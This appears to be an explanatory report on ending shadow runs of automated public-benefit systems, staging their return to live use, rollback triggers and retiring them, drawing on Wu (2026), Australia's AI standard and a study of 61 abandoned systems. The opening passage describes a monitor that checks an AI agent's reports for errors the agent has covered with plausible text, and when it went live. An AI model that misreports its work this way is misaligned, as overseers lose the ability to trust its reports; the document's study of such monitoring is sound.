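Few operators have published an account of how they decided to end a shadow run. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) gives one, for a component that checks an AI agent's reports for internal errors that the agent has turned into plausible text. In shadow mode the component's verdicts appeared only in a labelled section of a daily report, while in live use they would lower the agent's quality scores and alert a person. Wu worried that the component's builders would also decide whether it was ready, and had already seen useful safeguards in the same system stay in shadow mode indefinitely out of caution.

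Wu set the conditions for going live before reading the shadow data. Every recurring false alarm had to be fixed, and days without an alarm had to cost almost nothing to run. The component also had to catch at least one real error or raise no alarms for the whole period. On its first production run, a rule against repeated filler text flagged a star rating that about ten sources used legitimately. Wu fixed the rule the same day. The official shadow period began the next day and lasted 26 days without an alarm, so the component went live.

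Twenty-six days without an alarm prove very little about the component. If each day counts as one case, it could still raise a false alarm on about one day in nine. The 26 days also don't show that it would notice a real error. In a separate test, it missed all four examples of a kind that its fixed rules did not cover. It also raised no alarms in the first 12 recorded days of live use, so Wu reports its precision as undefined. All of this evidence comes from one system, and Wu and an AI assistant judged their own work.

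A quiet period is a reasonable condition for returning a monitoring tool to live use if its operator can switch it back with one setting. A benefit office needs a stricter condition, because its system can look harmless in a period with few difficult claims. The office should require a minimum number of checked refusals.

Wu's dates also show how easily such rules can be finalised late. According to the paper's summary, the rules for analysing live results were set before the live period, but Wu finalised them on 31 July, five days after the first live day. Elsewhere Wu claims only that nobody had read the data by then.

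While preparing the switch to live use, Wu discovered that the live setting never reached the program, which would have stayed in shadow mode while its operator believed it was live. Wu also found that test software had been adding invented failures to the real record about three times a day for roughly two months. A benefit office should test the switch back to live use as carefully as it tested the switch to shadow mode, and check that its log contains only real claims.

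### Coming back in stages

Even good evidence from a shadow run doesn't show how staff and claimants will react to the outputs. The office can limit the damage from a mistake by bringing back one kind of output at a time, with a watch period after each change, as Microsoft also advises. The periods in this table are examples for an office with 2,000 claims a day, or 500,000 a year.

| Stage | What the system does | Watch period | Go back if |
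|---|---|---|---|
| **Advisory mode** | Shows its output after the caseworker has recorded a decision, which the caseworker may then change | 4 weeks | The changes make decisions worse |
| **Favourable decisions** | Pays the claims it approves, while caseworkers decide the rest | 8 weeks | Random checks find more wrong payments than caseworkers make |
| **Adverse decisions with review** | Proposes refusals, which a caseworker must confirm before any letter goes out | Until staff have checked 1,000 proposed refusals without seeing the system's result | The old fault returns, or wrongful refusals exceed the agreed number |

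Advisory mode comes first because a person still decides every claim. But a high score can sway a caseworker, so if only the refusals were faulty, the office could reasonably start with automatic approvals.

The third stage needs a separate check because a caseworker who has seen a proposed refusal may just agree with it. At a refusal rate of 12%, the system proposes 240 refusals a day. Other caseworkers can decide a random 50 of these each day from the file alone. This takes about three people a full working day, and the sample reaches 1,000 cases after 20 working days.

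The office may not need the third stage. Deciding all 2,000 claims by hand takes about 111 caseworkers. If the system approves 1,760 of them, staff need to decide only the other 240, which takes about 13 caseworkers. Letting the system propose refusals for those 240 saves no staff time if reviewing a refusal takes as long as deciding a claim, and a quicker review protects the claimant less. Many offices could therefore stop after the second stage and keep most of the savings.

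The office can return the system to shadow mode only if there are enough caseworkers to make the decisions, so it shouldn't release the extra ones until the last watch period is over. Some triggers can work without a meeting. For example, if the system normally refuses 240 people a day, chance alone will very rarely push the number above 290, so software could return the system to shadow mode at that point. The cause may turn out to be an unusual group of claims, but a few days in shadow mode do less harm than a few days of wrongful refusals.

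*Statement 36* of the Australian government's AI technical standard includes a similar trigger. Under it, agencies should define critical failures in advance and return automatically to the last stable version when one occurs. A person has to analyse any other failure and decide what to do. Agencies should also move work gradually between the old and new versions, and test that a service is stable before sending it any work.

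These criteria suit software that crashes better than software that treats people wrongly. Moving work gradually protects the computers from overload, and a stability test shows that the program runs. The Australian penalty software could have passed such a test during the 27 months in which it cancelled payments unlawfully, because it ran as built. The statement also specifies no deadline for returning to service, no standard of evidence and no decision-maker. A rollback can't remove a fault that was there from the start, so the office may have to return the system to shadow mode instead.

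### Replacing or retiring the system

If the office can't repair the system by the deadline, it can replace it or stop using software for the decision. A silent trial without errors is evidence only for the version tested, so a replacement needs its own trial. A simpler system may be easier to keep working. Courts in Spokane, Washington, spent almost three years testing and adjusting a pretrial tool for assessing defendants. Staff left, the software had faults, and it was hard to connect to the state's court data. Officials then switched to an off-the-shelf tool that needed less information.

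The Spokane case is one of 61 in *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), the main study of abandoned public systems. The study covers systems in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States that governments had paused, cancelled or banned by September 2020. Of the 61 cases, 31 had already been in use, nine ended after a pilot and three ended during development. The other 18 were bans or moratoriums imposed in advance, many of them on police use of facial recognition.

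Most of the cancellations had several causes. In 31 of the 61 cases, the government doubted that the system worked. Civil society groups had criticised or protested against 26 of the systems, and journalists had investigated 24. Legal action played a part in 19 cases, concern within government about privacy or bias in 13, and a critical official review in 12. Once a system was in use, stopping it usually took outside pressure. Of the 31 systems that had been in use, 18 ended because of a government review or a legal challenge, and 17 had attracted critical media coverage.

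Redden and colleagues caution that they worked mainly from public documents and often couldn't be certain what caused a decision. Their list is also incomplete. An agency that quietly switched off a useless system would probably not appear on it, so the figures may exaggerate the role of courts and journalists. Because nobody knows how many systems stayed in use, the study can't show how often governments ought to retire one.

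Some of the cases are still good examples of when retirement is right:

- **The law forbids the system.** In February 2020 a Dutch court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI, a system for detecting welfare and tax fraud, violated the right to private life. More accurate scores would not have solved that problem.
- **The system is wrong too often.** Sweden stopped using software that checked whether unemployed people had met their obligations after a review found that 10% to 15% of its decisions were wrong.
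- **The system doesn't help enough.** Bristol's council gave up a tool that rated the risk of benefit claims because it had not saved the expected work.

An office can add its own test by comparing the system with the people or rules that replaced it. If the comparison has not shown by the deadline that the system does less harm, the office has no good reason to bring it back.

The study doesn't show whether any of the 61 systems ran in shadow mode before being shut down or dropped. It has no category for shadow mode, and its descriptions of the closest cases are either unclear on this point or suggest a different kind of test. Los Angeles County tested a tool for predicting serious harm to children, but only on past reports. About 95% of its alarms were reportedly false. Police in the West Midlands, in England, tested a tool for predicting violent crime but never used it in their work. Its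 developers had claimed an accuracy of up to 75%, but tests found 14% to 19% for the West Midlands, and the force's ethics committee rejected further development. Redden and colleagues don't report whether the police ran the tool on new cases as they came in.

The New Zealand proposal to score newborns would have been the clearest example, but the minister stopped it before it began. It would have covered all 60,000 children born in a year and lasted two years, according to RNZ's *Child abuse risk study 'ethically flawed'* (2015), and the Children's Commissioner doubted that an ethics committee would have approved it. Vine's *MSD trials Predictive Risk Modelling* reports that the ethics application was withdrawn. Among the 61 cases, therefore, no government is known to have retired a system because of evidence from a hidden run.

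Retiring a system also means deciding what happens to its data. New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development, in *Vulnerable Children Predictive Modelling*, set a new deletion date for the data from its earlier feasibility research and made the data available to other approved researchers. A benefit office can cut the data feeds at once, but it should keep its locked copy of the decisions and logs, with a named person controlling access, until the last compensation claim is settled. It should then delete the copy.
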